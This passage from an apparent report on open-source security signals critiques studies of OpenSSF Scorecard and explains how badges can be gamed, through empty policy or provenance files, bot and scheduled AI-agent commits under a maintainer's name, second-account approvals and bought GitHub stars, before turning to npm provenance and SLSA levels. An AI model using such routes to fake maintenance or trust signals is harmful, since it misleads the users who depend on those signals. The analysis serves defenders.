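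We can roughly estimate the size of this effect. In Zahan's data, results on the Vulnerabilities check had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 4.5 points. For a typical npm project, where several other checks are inconclusive, the check has about a tenth of the total weight, so it adds a spread of about 0.48 to the aggregate score, which has a spread of 1.2. Even if the other 17 checks were unrelated to vulnerabilities, the aggregate score and the Vulnerabilities check would have a correlation of about 0.4 (0.48 divided by 1.2), where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

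So the study would probably have found that higher scores go with fewer vulnerabilities even if every Scorecard check except Vulnerabilities were useless. The result therefore can't settle whether the other checks are useful. Dropping the Vulnerabilities check, recalculating the scores and rerunning the analysis would fix the problem. Zahan has published the dataset, so someone else could probably do this without much trouble.

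The results for MTTR and MTTU are less circular, since neither delay is part of the score. But the delays can still affect the score, because a project that is slow to replace vulnerable dependencies will have more open vulnerabilities at any given moment, which lowers its result on the check.

The outcome data also contained errors. Zahan found that many repositories scored 10 for Vulnerabilities in OpenSSF's public database, but running Scorecard directly on them at the same time showed known vulnerabilities in several. The study may therefore have counted some vulnerable projects as having no vulnerabilities.

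### Comparing similar projects

A simple comparison of high and low scorers isn't fair, because the two groups differ in many other ways. High scorers may be larger, older or more popular. Zahan addressed this with propensity score matching, which medical researchers also use when they can't run an experiment. A propensity score, which is separate from a Scorecard score, is the estimated probability that a project belongs to the high-scoring group, given its other characteristics.

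The researcher first chooses the characteristics. Zahan used six: the number of contributors, the time since the last commit, downloads, the number of direct dependencies, the age of the repository and its size. A statistical model then uses them to estimate each project's propensity score. Suppose a library has five contributors, is six years old and is downloaded 100,000 times a week. The model might estimate that 40% of projects like it are high scorers. If the library is a high scorer, the researcher pairs it with a low scorer whose propensity score is also close to 40%. The researcher leaves out projects without a close enough partner. The average difference between partners is the matched difference in the table.

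Matching only controls for characteristics the researcher has measured. Suppose that a company pays the maintainer of one of the two libraries to work on security one day a week. She turns on branch protection, which raises the score, and updates the dependencies, which removes vulnerabilities. The libraries still match on all six characteristics, so the method attributes the whole difference in vulnerabilities to the score, although branch protection did nothing to reduce them. Skill, money and a maintainer's attitude to security could all have this effect, and none of them is in the data.

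Matching also can't show whether projects adopted good practices before or after their vulnerabilities fell, because all the scores come from a single point in time. The study supports only the claim that higher scores and better security outcomes go together, and even that needs a correction for the circularity. Zahan's conclusion that higher scores "improve security outcomes" is stronger than the data support.

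Matching may make the circularity worse. Paired projects have similar numbers of contributors and have been active equally recently, so they will often get similar results on checks like Maintained and Code-Review. More of the difference between their scores will then come from the other checks, including Vulnerabilities.

A hidden cause like the paid maintainer matters little to a user choosing between two libraries. If well-funded projects have higher scores and fewer vulnerabilities, the score is useful to her even if branch protection contributes nothing. But the cause matters to a maintainer deciding whether to spend a weekend on branch protection, who needs to know whether that work will help. The circularity is a problem for both, since a user can already look up a project's known vulnerabilities in OSV.

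The matched results also varied between types of project. Zahan divided the projects into thirds by each of the six characteristics and looked at the third with the strongest effect. High scorers did 28% to 48% better on open vulnerabilities in all six groups, but some of the strongest effects on MTTU favored low scorers. Among the least downloaded third of projects, high scorers took 146 days longer than low scorers to update their dependencies, and among the third with the least recent commits they took 212 days longer. This matters because users might well want a badge most for obscure packages that nobody else has vetted.

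### Code review looks harmful and a licence looks helpful

Zahan also examined each check separately, except Vulnerabilities. Projects that scored high on Code-Review had more open vulnerabilities, a longer MTTR and a longer MTTU than similar projects that scored low. High scores on Branch-Protection and Dependency-Update-Tool were also associated with more open vulnerabilities, while high scores on License, Contributors and Pinned-Dependencies were associated with fewer.

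Adding a licence file to a repository can't remove a vulnerability, and Zahan accepts that the License check has no inherent link to security. If projects with a licence still have fewer vulnerabilities, the most likely reason is that careful maintainers both add licences and prevent vulnerabilities. The same could be true of any other check that is associated with better outcomes.

Zahan explains the Code-Review result differently, suggesting that projects with code review find more of their vulnerabilities. This would be a good explanation if the study had counted only vulnerabilities in each project's own code, but the count covers all dependencies, and most npm packages have no reported vulnerabilities of their own. Reviewing changes to one package doesn't usually uncover vulnerabilities in another. Zahan's suggestion also doesn't explain why these projects were slower to update.

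If researchers take fewer vulnerabilities as evidence that a practice works, and more vulnerabilities as evidence that it helps people find them, no result could count against the practice. Researchers have to decide in advance what a bad result would look like.

The aggregate score was associated with better outcomes overall, while the individual checks gave mixed results. Zahan's thesis suggests another possible explanation for this difference, that practices reinforce each other when projects adopt them together. For open vulnerabilities, though, a simpler explanation is that the aggregate score includes the Vulnerabilities check and the individual analysis doesn't.

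The models of individual checks seemed to predict outcomes much better than those from 2022, with an R-squared of 39% for open vulnerabilities, 50% for MTTR and 32% for MTTU. But they also used the six project characteristics as predictors and predicted different outcomes, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from Scorecard. Even without the checks, a project's age and number of dependencies would probably predict a good deal about open vulnerabilities in its dependencies.

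### Sixty-six farming projects

Dudhaiya, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *AgOSS*, studied 66 repositories of software that farms rely on, from the programs inside field sensors to websites for keeping farm records. Of these, 55 were designed for agriculture and 11 were more general, such as operating systems for small devices. For each project they ran Scorecard, listed the dependencies and looked them up in OSV. They also checked which of the vulnerabilities were in CISA's catalogue of those that attackers are known to have exploited.

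Dudhaiya and colleagues detected no association between a project's score and the number of its vulnerabilities, their density, or the number that attackers had exploited. The score was associated with how active the project's community was, and vulnerabilities varied with the type of software. They conclude that "hardening governance checks will not reduce inherited dependency risk", meaning the risk that comes from a project's dependencies.

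This conclusion is too strong for 66 projects. With that few, a correlation has to reach about 0.24 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so the study could easily miss a weak but real relationship. It is still good evidence against a strong relationship in this kind of software. Its advantage over the npm study is the check against CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, which are much closer to real harm than vulnerabilities nobody has used.

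Dudhaiya and colleagues also found that the agricultural projects scored far lower on Scorecard than other projects. When they compared each one with up to three non-agricultural projects that used the same programming language and were similar in size, age, popularity and activity, the remaining gap was not statistically significant. The number of contributors was the characteristic most consistently associated with better results. As with research software, a large part of what Scorecard measures seems to be how many people contribute to a project.

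### Reports depend on how hard people look

All of these studies count reported vulnerabilities. That count depends on how many vulnerabilities the software contains and what share of them people find (the recall of the search).

Suppose a popular project contains 20 hidden vulnerabilities. Security researchers examine it regularly and find half of them, so it gets 10 reports. A little-known project contains 10 hidden vulnerabilities, but researchers rarely look at it and find only 5% of them on average, which gives 0.5 reports. The popular project has twice as many vulnerabilities but gets, on average, 20 times as many reports.

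In that example the counts at least rank the two projects correctly, but they can also rank them wrongly. If the obscure project had 40 vulnerabilities and the recall stayed at 5%, it would get two reports and look five times safer than the popular project, despite having twice as many vulnerabilities. The gap would widen once the maintainers fixed every reported vulnerability, leaving 10 in the popular project and 38 in the obscure one.

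Real differences in recall can be this large. Zahan and colleagues cite a study of OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system, in which researchers found 1,047 vulnerabilities using five techniques. At the time, OpenMRS had 11 reported CVEs, about one for every 95 vulnerabilities the researchers found. They also cite an older study of bug reports, which found that 39% of vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and 62% in the MySQL database never reached the common vulnerability databases. Elder (2024), in *Applying Software Security Assessments in Realistic Contexts*, likewise found that more and better detection can uncover hidden vulnerabilities.

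This is called detection bias, and it probably explains at least part of the 2022 result. Popular projects get more attention from outsiders and have more contributors to review code, which raises their scores. Projects with higher scores could therefore have more reported vulnerabilities even if the practices prevented some.

Detection bias works differently in the npm study, which counted only vulnerabilities that were still open. A well-run project that received ten reports in five years and fixed them all would count as a 10 in the 2022 study and a 0 in the npm study. The two studies can therefore reach opposite results even if the data in both are correct. But the npm count still depends on how closely people have examined each project's dependencies. A project that uses well-known, heavily studied packages may have more known vulnerabilities than one that uses obscure packages nobody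 has checked. A maintainer could reduce the count by switching to obscure packages, which might well make the project less safe.

### The surge in reports in 2026

The number of reports has recently grown fast, and tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities are one likely cause. According to Safety's *npm's AI Severity Number Doesn't Mean What It Looks Like*, GitHub reviewed and published 2,135 advisories (public notices about vulnerabilities) for npm packages between January and June 2026, not counting those it later withdrew. The 2022 study found 3,655 usable npm vulnerabilities in the entire history of two databases up to September 2022. The counting rules differ, so the comparison is approximate, but half a year now produces more than half as many reports as that entire period.

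The new reports are very unevenly spread. Safety, a security company, found that 550 of the 2,135 advisories, more than a quarter, concerned a single AI tool called openclaw. Including openclaw makes AI tools look less dangerous than other software, because 44.5% of the advisories about AI tools were of high or critical severity, compared with 54.7% of the rest. Without openclaw, the figure for AI tools rises to 65%.

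Researchers using these numbers to study Scorecard would have to decide whether to include openclaw. If they kept it, its score would heavily influence the results, whatever that score was. In 2022, Zahan and colleagues removed four packages with unusually many vulnerabilities, the highest count being 217. Applying the same rule to the 2026 data would mean discarding a quarter of the reports.

The date of a study also matters more than it used to. Suppose researchers examined the example library in December 2025 and again in June 2026, and in between someone ran a new tool on one of its dependencies and found six vulnerabilities that had been there all along. The library's code wouldn't have changed, but it would have gone from a high score with no known vulnerabilities to a low score with six. Both results would support the claim that higher scores go with fewer vulnerabilities, but only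 because the score includes the count. A surge in reports could therefore make the circular result look stronger.

More searching would eventually make the vulnerability counts more reliable if people searched all projects equally hard. A quarter of the reports concern one project, so they have not done so yet.

### A study that would do better

In 2022, Zahan and colleagues called for a long-term study that records when projects adopt security practices and when people find vulnerabilities. Much of the data already exists, since OpenSSF publishes the results of its weekly scans and vulnerability databases record the dates of reports and fixes.

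A better study would first record the scores on a particular day, before anyone knows the outcome, and recalculate them without the Vulnerabilities check. The researchers would commit in writing to a method, including the cut-off between high and low scores. The change from 75 days slower to 217 days faster shows why this matters. The researchers would also record each project's popularity, age and number of contributors, and compare similar projects.

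The next step would be for auditors who don't know the scores to spend the same amount of time on each of 200 projects, half of them high scorers. At 40 hours per project, this would take 8,000 hours, or four to five years of work for one person. If the auditors found 40% of the vulnerabilities in every project, they would find eight of the 20 in the popular project and four of the 10 in the obscure one, which matches the true ratio of two to one.

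Spending equal hours on each project doesn't guarantee equal recall, since a large, complicated project is harder to audit than a small one. The researchers could test this by planting known vulnerabilities in private copies of the code before giving the copies to the auditors. If the auditors found eight out of 20 planted vulnerabilities, the recall would be about 40%, and the researchers could use this to estimate how many real ones the auditors had missed. The estimate would be rough, since planted vulnerabilities may be easier to find than real ones.

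Attackers never use most vulnerabilities, so finding them doesn't measure harm. The study should also follow the projects for a couple of years and record which ones attackers exploit, using CISA's catalogue and other sources. It should separately record malicious releases, like those of axios, because the CVE catalogue mostly leaves them out.

Attacks are rare, so the researchers would need a large sample to detect a difference. If attackers exploited a vulnerability in two out of every 1,000 low-scoring projects over two years, and in one out of every 1,000 high-scoring ones, the researchers would need about 23,500 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They couldn't audit that many, but OpenSSF's weekly scan covers a million projects, so they could follow a large group using public records and audit only a small sample of it. They would still have to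 compare projects of similar popularity, because attackers prefer popular targets and people notice attacks on them sooner.

All this would show whether the score predicts vulnerabilities, but researchers would need an experiment to find out whether raising it prevents them. They could recruit 400 projects that want help, choose half by lottery, and pay for someone to set up code review, branch protection and the other practices the score measures. The lottery would spread skill, money, attitudes to security and unmeasured characteristics roughly evenly between the two halves. Auditing all 400 projects two years later would show whether the practices themselves reduce vulnerabilities, at least in projects whose maintainers adopted them in earnest.

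## How can a project earn a badge without becoming safer, and what stops it?

A project can raise its score by adding the things a tool looks for without doing the work behind them. The maintainer of the example library could raise its score from 3.6 to 5.4 in about ten minutes without changing its code.

She needs two small files. The first is a `SECURITY.md` with an email address and two sentences about reporting vulnerabilities, which raises Security-Policy from 0 to 10. That check has a weight of 5, so it adds 50 points. The second switches on Dependabot, GitHub's update bot, which proposes newer versions of her dependencies. That raises Dependency-Update-Tool from 0 to 10 and adds 75 points. Both checks already counted towards the average, so the total weight stays at 70. Her points rise from 250 to 375, which makes her average 375/70, or about 5.4.

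The library now scores 5.4, the same as setec, and would rank in the top quarter of Apache's repositories. The gain is smaller in OpenSSF's public database, from 4.3 to 5.2, because the weekly scan skips the Dependency-Update-Tool check. Whether this is gaming depends on what she does next. Reading the mailbox and merging the bot's proposals would make her users safer, but the library keeps its 5.4 even if she does neither and they are no safer.

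### When a signal stops being informative

A measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in the 1970s.

Suppose that 20 out of 100 libraries answer vulnerability reports and 80 ignore them. When nobody rewards having a security policy file, 15 of the 20 have one, and so do 4 of the 80. A user who sees a file can be 79% confident (15 out of 19) that someone will answer. Then large companies start refusing libraries without a file. Now all 20 responsive libraries have one, but so do 60 of the others. The user's confidence should drop to 25%, only slightly above the 20% she would have without checking for a file.

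*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) opens with a similar law by the social scientist Donald Campbell. Campbell added that the pressure distorts the activity the number is supposed to track. A maintainer with one free evening might write policy files because they earn points, and put off fixing a bug that earns none.

Signalling theory explains which measures resist gaming. A signal is informative only if it is hard enough to fake that sending it is worthwhile for an honest project but not for a dishonest one. The policy file fails this test because it takes five minutes to write, whether or not anyone reads the mailbox it lists.

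Code review seems to do better. A team of three who already review each other's changes can show approvals with no extra work, while a lone maintainer would have to find a second person, which could take months. But she could also open a second GitHub account and approve her own changes within minutes. How well a badge resists gaming depends on the effort needed for the easiest fake, which is often far less than the real practice requires. The effort per project also falls with repetition, since someone who publishes 300 malicious packages can copy the same policy file into all of them.

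Goodhart's law only applies if somebody rewards the number, and so far the rewards for a good Scorecard result seem modest. For *Do Low OpenSSF Scorecard Scores for Libraries Shipped With WordPress Plugins Matter?*, the security company Plugin Vulnerabilities looked up the scores of the seven outside libraries in a Google plugin with more than four million active installations. Google has backed Scorecard from the start, yet four of the seven scored below 4. The lowest, at 3.3, had a 0 on Maintained because its last update was in 2019. If Google doesn't drop a library that scores 3.3, the library's maintainer has little reason to game the score.

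Nesbitt, who builds ecosyste.ms, a public database of open-source packages, warns that once a score affects funding, projects will enable "the checkboxes that move the number" and skip the work. The same risk applies when companies set a minimum score.

### The main routes

| Route | Evidence that it happens | Who would use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Files with nothing behind them | Scorecard's rules allow it, but nobody has a good count | Careless maintainers |
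| Untrue questionnaire answers | Possible | Vendors seeking sales |
| Bot commits that look like maintenance | Documented, mostly without intent | Careless maintainers |
| AI agents committing on a schedule under a person's name | The tools exist, and disclosed AI commits are common | Careless maintainers, attackers |
| Approvals from a second or colluding account | Possible, and OpenSSF warns of it | Lone maintainers, attackers |
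| Bought stars | Documented on a large scale | Attackers, start-ups |

### Files and forms

Scorecard takes release files at face value, as it does the policy file. Under OpenSSF's rules, Signed-Releases gives 8 points if each recent GitHub release comes with a signature file and 10 if it comes with a SLSA provenance file. Because the check only looks at file names, the maintainer could publish a release with an empty file whose name ends in `.intoto.jsonl`. The check would no longer be inconclusive, and her score would rise to 450/77.5, or 5.8.

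Projects can also tell Scorecard to ignore a known vulnerability. Suppose a maintainer's project scores 5.4, and six vulnerabilities in its dependencies lower that to 4.7. She can restore the 5.4 by listing all six in a file called `osv-scanner.toml`, with a reason for each. Allowing this makes sense because many reported vulnerabilities don't affect the projects that inherit them, for example when the flaw is in a function the project never calls. But Scorecard doesn't check whether the reasons are valid, so users have to open the file and read them.

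Most people who use these routes are probably careless rather than dishonest. They copy a template that already contains the right files and give them no further thought. Nesbitt complains that a template project set up over a weekend can outscore one with twenty years of careful security work on its own servers.

Untrue answers on the Best Practices form require more intent, or at least an overly optimistic view of the project. They are hardly worth giving to raise a Scorecard score, since a passing badge would move the example library only from 5.4 to 5.5. A vendor whose customers ask for the badge itself has more to gain. The closest documented case is minimal compliance with the US requirement for lists of software components, which is less serious than lying but comes from the same incentive.

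### Activity without a maintainer

The Maintained check counts commits, and OpenSSF's description of it makes no exception for bots. Suppose the maintainer of the example library lets an update bot merge its own proposals and then loses interest. If the bot merges thirteen updates every 90 days, the library keeps its 10 on Maintained. Once the last 30 or so commits are all from the bot, Code-Review becomes inconclusive, because OpenSSF doesn't judge a project on bot activity alone. The library's 375 points are then divided by 62.5, which gives a score of 6.0.

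So the library would score higher after she abandoned it than while she was working on it. Without the automatic merging, her departure would have lowered the score to 4.3. Users would also be worse off in one respect, because nobody would review the updates before they were merged.

Nesbitt writes that update bots can keep a repository looking active for years after the last person stopped reading its notifications. This is usually unintentional, and anyone who checks the record can see the bot's name.

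Deliberate fakes don't leave that trace. The script listed in ecosyste.ms' *GitHub Commit Bot* adds a line of text to a repository and commits it under the user's own name, skipping some days to look more realistic. Its documentation includes an example from 2019. The script seems to have been a joke about the activity calendars on people's GitHub profiles, but thirteen such commits in 90 days would earn a project full marks on the Maintained check.

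AI agents make this much harder to spot. Nesbitt notes that coding agents such as Claude Code can now run tasks on a schedule, so a repository can fill up with plausible maintenance commits under a person's name while that person is doing something else. Anyone who opens a commit can see that a line of nonsense text is filler, but a tidy documentation fix looks like real maintenance.

The best data on this come from Nesbitt's *Weekend at Bernie's II* (2026). He sorted about 6,000 repositories behind heavily used packages by whether people, rather than bots, were working on them. Between May and November 2026, 421 that had been dead, dormant or impossible to judge became active. In the 416 of these on GitHub, commits that disclosed AI use rose from 3.3% of human-authored commits in the six months before May to 7.9% in the six months after, across 95 repositories. These are minimum figures,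 since many people don't disclose AI use.

Much of this activity was real work, though it looks like the start of a problem. Nesbitt found that 566 of the 778 disclosed AI commits after May came from the person who had already contributed most to the repository. Maintainers of 43 revived repositories released fixes for vulnerabilities in their own code. The rack-proxy project was dead in May, but its original author has since made 39 commits with an agent's help and shipped three releases with security improvements. Nesbitt thinks that agents made the backlog small enough to clear, and that the old maintainers knew the code well enough to check the results.

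With the tools in place, scheduled agents can work unattended under a person's name. His data can't show how many commits nobody checked, so no one knows how common this is.

### Approvals from a second account

If the maintainer approved her own changes from a second account, Code-Review would rise from 0 to 10 and the library's score from 5.4 to 6.4. Merging the changes from that account would count as a review even without a written approval. OpenSSF warns in its documentation that a reviewer may be colluding with a malicious developer or be the same person.

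The trade in GitHub stars shows that large networks of fake accounts exist, but they don't seem to be reviewing code. He and colleagues sorted the accounts in these networks by activity and found that 78% did almost nothing except give stars. About 15% looked more realistic, with their own repositories and commits. Comments and pull requests, which take more effort to fake, were rare.

A patient attacker has less need for a fake reviewer. In the 2024 attack on xz, a compression tool used on most Linux systems, someone spent about two years as a helpful contributor and became a maintainer before adding a backdoor. The attacker's earlier work was real and received genuine approvals. Sloppy approval by honest colleagues is probably far more common than either kind of attack, and Scorecard can't distinguish it from careful review.

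### Bought stars

Many developers treat stars as a reason to trust a project, but people can buy fake ones for very little. Sellers listed by He and colleagues in July 2024 charged between $0.10 and about $1.60 per star, and some promised delivery within hours.

To find bought stars, the researchers searched GitHub's public activity records from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that gave one star and then did almost nothing else, and for groups of at least 50 accounts that kept starring the same repositories within 30 days of each other. Sellers have trouble avoiding the second pattern when customers expect quick delivery. The researchers found six million suspected fake stars. They also found 18,617 repositories with a sudden spike in which fake stars made up more than half of the total in some month.

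The researchers couldn't check individual stars, but two tests suggest that their detection method works. It caught 81% of the repositories in a known malware campaign. By January 2025, 90% of the repositories the method had flagged were no longer on GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample.

Most buyers of stars seem to be criminals. The deleted repositories had names that promised pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and the researchers infer that most were traps that installed malware. About 30% of the remaining repositories were spam or traps. The rest were mostly ordinary projects, and AI projects were the largest group. Start-ups have a motive to buy stars because some investors look at star counts.

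It is less clear that bought stars influence developers choosing a library. Only 229 of the 18,617 repositories were linked to packages in a registry, and 70% of those packages had no other package depending on them. Fake stars were followed by a few more real stars for two months, about a fifth of the effect that real stars had. After that, they were followed by fewer. Shen, Sood and Weitzel found in an experiment that bought stars had no effect on downloads. They also used a script to raise the median download count of some Python packages from about 20 to 100, and four months later found no detectable effect on further downloads.

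These were small doses, and the researchers note that their experiments couldn't detect whether just one organisation had installed a malicious package, which might be all an attacker wants. They also suggest the risk could be greater when AI agents choose the packages.

### Badges backed by a live test

The strongest evidence that badges can be accurate predates most of these pressures. Trockman and colleagues studied 294,941 npm packages in 2017, of which 46% displayed at least one badge. They separated badges that showed the result of a test, such as whether the code currently builds, from those that displayed a looked-up number or a statement, such as "PRs welcome".

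The tested badges were mostly reliable. Among packages with a badge for quality checks, 93.5% had tests, whereas the researchers found no tests in 39% of packages overall. After allowing for size and popularity, the odds that a package had tests were 18 times higher if it had such a badge. Packages with a badge tracking outdated dependencies had 27% higher odds of having all their dependencies up to date. Projects with badges offering support took 30% longer to close issues than projects without them, although the sample was small and the researchers couldn't explain why.

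A tested badge is hard to fake because the image comes from the service that ran the test. If the build breaks, the badge turns red automatically. To turn it green again, the maintainer has to either fix the build or weaken the tests. Trockman and colleagues warn about weakened tests, such as those written only to raise the displayed percentage.

The effects were also partly temporary. Dependencies became fresher by a factor of about 2.5 in the month when projects added their first badge, then slowly went out of date again. This decline was about 80% slower if the badge tracked dependencies. Projects seem to do a general tidy-up around the time they add a badge, and a badge that keeps checking helps the result last.

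This evidence has limits for security. The study measured tests and updates. The researchers report a similar result for a score based on known vulnerabilities, but they couldn't separate the badge's effect from that of the tool behind it. The dependency badge added very little information for readers who could already see when a package was last updated and how many dependencies it had. Projects also had less to gain from gaming badges in 2017, because OpenSSF hadn't yet created Scorecard and companies couldn't use it to set minimum scores.

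Later results are less encouraging. *A Lot of Talk and a Badge* found that the achievement badges GitHub awards to individuals correlated poorly with qualities such as timeliness and willingness to collaborate. Introducing them had no effect on behaviour, except for one that reflects popularity. The badges count activity on the site, such as merging pull requests, and none of them tests the quality of the work. The closest follow-up for projects is the 2025 npm study of Scorecard, but its main result is hard to interpret because the score included the vulnerabilities it was supposed to predict.

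### Ticking boxes can still help

A maintainer who cares only about the score may still end up with a safer project, because some checks award points for the protection itself. If she turns on branch protection to gain points, GitHub stops anyone from overwriting the main branch's history, including an attacker who has stolen a contributor's password. Similarly, Token-Permissions rewards limiting what a hijacked workflow can do, and Pinned-Dependencies rewards keeping a project on a known copy of a build tool, which protects it if someone tampers with the original.

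Other checks award points for things that only suggest a protection exists. A policy file is useless if nobody reads the mailbox it lists, and an update bot is useless if nobody merges its proposals. In the npm study, projects that scored high on Dependency-Update-Tool had more open vulnerabilities than similar projects that scored low. This weakens the case for giving ten points for turning on a bot, though it doesn't show that the bots do harm.

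OpenSSF's Security Slam is meant to use the appeal of badges to get real security work done. Projects have about a month to earn up to six badges. OpenSSF reports results for Kubescape, a security tool for Kubernetes, which runs programs across large groups of machines. Kubescape's maintainers spent an estimated 25 to 30 hours guiding volunteers, who put in another 125 to 150. Together they merged about 85 security-related changes. More than ten repositories got pinned build tools and tighter workflow permissions, both of which improve security directly.

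Several of the other badges were for paperwork, such as updating the project's security description. Paperwork has some value, since the old description was so outdated that newer tools rejected it. The Mechanizer badge is better designed than most because it requires regular Scorecard and Baseline scans, so somebody should notice if the project slips after the event.

The figures are the project's own estimates, published by the organiser, and they count work done, not whether Kubescape has fewer vulnerabilities as a result. The 150 to 180 hours are about a month's full-time work for one person, but Kubescape spread them over more than 24 people and a dozen repositories. The maintainer of the example library has no such help, so the ten-minute route will look more attractive to her.

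### Remedies and their costs

Scorecard already publishes individual findings as structured results, so a company can ignore those that are easy to fake. But users then have to decide which findings matter to them, and most wanted a badge so they wouldn't have to. A single finding can also mislead. OpenSSF gives the example of a user who wants to be sure that a repository isn't archived. In November 2026, Nesbitt counted 361 critical repositories that were dead and archived, and another 361 that were dead but not archived. A company that checked only whether a repository was archived would miss half of the dead ones.

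Scorecard could check signatures instead of file names, but scans would be slower and more results would be inconclusive. *OpenSSF Scorecard Audit is Complete!* (Wooste, 2025) describes an audit that found nine security issues in Scorecard's own tools, none worse than medium severity, but looking for flaws in the tools is different from testing how easily projects can fool them. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) has a design that would suit such a test. Its researchers made nine copies of each of six real projects and gave most of them different trust signals, including signatures from the wrong identity, as a forged release would have. OpenSSF could run Scorecard on similar copies to see which forgeries raise the score.

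Leaving bots out of the Maintained check would fix the score of the abandoned library that gets 6.0, provided that automated commits are labelled as such. OpenSSF has been cautious about treating bots separately in code review, because an attacker can make an unsigned commit look as if a bot wrote it. If the Maintained check ignored bots, people would instead be tempted to pass off automated commits as their own. Discounting AI-assisted commits would be worse, since it would penalise people like rack-proxy's author for disclosing AI use and encourage others to stop disclosing it.

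Measuring whether maintainers respond to outsiders would be better than counting commits. Nesbitt's data contain an accidental test of this. In May, 1,086 critical repositories had been silent for a year, with no sign of whether anyone still maintained them. Outsiders then filed an issue or proposed a change in 189 of them. A maintainer closed or merged something in 94 and made commits without answering the outsider in 17. Nothing happened in the remaining 78. Commit counts would not have distinguished the first two groups. Responses are an imperfect measure too, because finished, reliable software may get no requests and an agent can write replies as well as commits.

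He et al. suggest giving more weight to stars from established users or from developers who actually use the software. Scorecard could similarly count a code review approval only if the reviewer has a record in other projects. This would stop someone from approving their own code with a second account created in ten minutes, but not an attacker prepared to wait two years. Reviews from honest newcomers would also count for nothing at first.

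Random spot checks are the obvious remedy for untrue questionnaire answers, but they deter lying only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a badge is worth 100 hours of work to a vendor, and filling in the form falsely takes two. If OpenSSF checks one badge in 50 each year, and the vendor thinks only a year ahead, the penalty for getting caught must be worth more than 4,900 hours to outweigh the gain from lying. If it checks one in five, the penalty must exceed 490 hours. A vendor that only has its badge taken away loses 100 hours of value, which is too little to deter it at either rate. A large enough penalty would have to come from elsewhere, such as a contract that treats a false answer as a breach.

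The checks needn't take much time. If 10,000 projects had badges, checking one in 50 each year at three hours each would take 600 hours, or about four months' work for one person. An applicant could pay an outside body to do it, but that body's income would then come from the applicants it passes. Testing whether anyone reads the security mailbox would be harder to justify, because fake reports would add to the work of volunteers who are already struggling with the number they receive. Nesbitt cites GitHub figures showing that private vulnerability reports rose from about 550 a week in January 2026 to more than 3,000 a week for most of May.

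Trockman and colleagues found that improvements fade, which is a good argument for making badges expire. Scorecard's Maintained check already does this in effect, because commits stop counting after 90 days. The check also gives new repositories a 0, which seemed unfair to setec but is useful here because waiting is one of the few things an attacker can't speed up with a script. About 84% of the repositories with bought stars had less than ten days of activity, partly because GitHub deletes them, and would have scored 0.

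Attackers can still prepare in advance. He et al. found one repository that looked like an ordinary machine-learning project for six months after its creation, until someone added a link to malware. If badges expire, maintainers must fill in the same form every year, and those most likely to let a badge lapse are those whose software is finished and who have no interest in badges.

To revoke a badge, somebody has to decide that the project cheated, and they will sometimes be wrong. In a study of bought GitHub stars, He and colleagues mostly avoid naming the repositories they flagged, because even if their method were 99% accurate, about 180 of those repositories would be innocent. GitHub can use private information, such as internet addresses, to be more certain. Even so, the researchers found malicious repositories that had lost all their bought stars while the malware was still available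 to download.

Removing a badge also does not help people who installed the software while the badge was displayed, so they need a warning. The security company Socket has tried using data from He and colleagues to alert customers if any of their dependencies has a history of bought stars. When the researchers reported on the alert, it had appeared for 283 of two million lists of software components supplied by customers.

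## What does provenance prove, and how did malware come to carry it?

Provenance proves which repository held a package's source code, which workflow ran the build, and which service's machines it ran on. It is hard to forge, but in 2026 several attackers received genuine signatures for malicious packages by gaining access to real projects and publishing through the projects' own build systems.

### How a package gets its provenance

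The maintainer of the example library uploads new versions to npm from her laptop, so her packages have no provenance. To get it, she would write a release workflow and then tell npm which repository and which workflow file may publish the library. This arrangement is called trusted publishing. GitHub, which owns npm, made it generally available in July 2025. Each release would then go like this:

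1. She starts the release workflow. GitHub runs it on a temporary machine, which fetches the source code and builds the package.
2. GitHub issues the workflow a signed identity token, a kind of digital pass that lists the repository and workflow it belongs to.
3. npm compares the token with her registration. If they match, npm returns a credential that can publish the library and that expires within minutes, as Zorz (2026) explains in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*.
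4. The npm program on the build machine writes the provenance. This includes the repository, the exact commit, the workflow, and a hash of the package, which is a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters a single character.
5. The npm program presents an identity token to Sigstore, a free public signing service. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties a one-time signing key to this workflow, and the program signs the provenance with that key.
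6. Sigstore adds the signature to a public log. Anyone can search the log, and its design makes it hard to alter or remove an entry without someone noticing.

A user's tool can then compare the downloaded file's hash with the one in the provenance, and check the signature and the log entry. The tool or the user also has to check that the repository is the right one. A signature from an unknown repository is still valid, so this check only works if somebody knows which repository to expect.

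Once the workflow is running, npm automatically adds provenance to each release it publishes unless the maintainer turns this off, according to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025). She also no longer needs to keep a publishing password or token on her laptop, so a thief who takes the laptop won't find one there.

Moving to a workflow would also raise her Scorecard result, from 3.6 to about 5.4 if she pinned the build tools and limited the workflow's permissions. The provenance would not contribute to that increase. The Signed-Releases check would still be inconclusive, because it looks for files attached to GitHub releases and her provenance would be on npm.

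### The three Build Levels

SLSA grades how far a user can trust provenance by looking at the system that produced it.

| Build Level | Requirement | What a user can rely on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Provenance exists | A description of the build, useful for catching mistakes but easy to forge |
| 2 | A hosted build service produces and signs the provenance | The package came from the stated repository and service, provided nobody tampered with the build from inside |
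| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing keys out of their reach | The same, even if hostile code ran in one of the project's other builds |

At Level 1, the maintainer could type the provenance record by hand on her laptop. At Level 2, a forger has to compromise the build service or the project's use of it. This is enough to expose many impostors, because someone who publishes a fake copy of a library under a confusingly similar name can't produce provenance from the genuine repository.

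According to SLSA, at Level 2 users have to trust every developer who can influence a project's builds, while at Level 3 they have to trust the build service. On GitHub, projects currently reach Level 3 by calling a shared workflow that somebody else maintains, so users have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

A valid signature alone doesn't show a user its SLSA level, because Level 2 and Level 3 signatures can look alike. The level depends on the service behind the signature, so somebody has to examine that service and decide which level it deserves. In an example from SLSA's specification, a security engineer does this once for each service, and software then accepts that service's signatures up to the level the engineer chose.

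### What a valid signature leaves out

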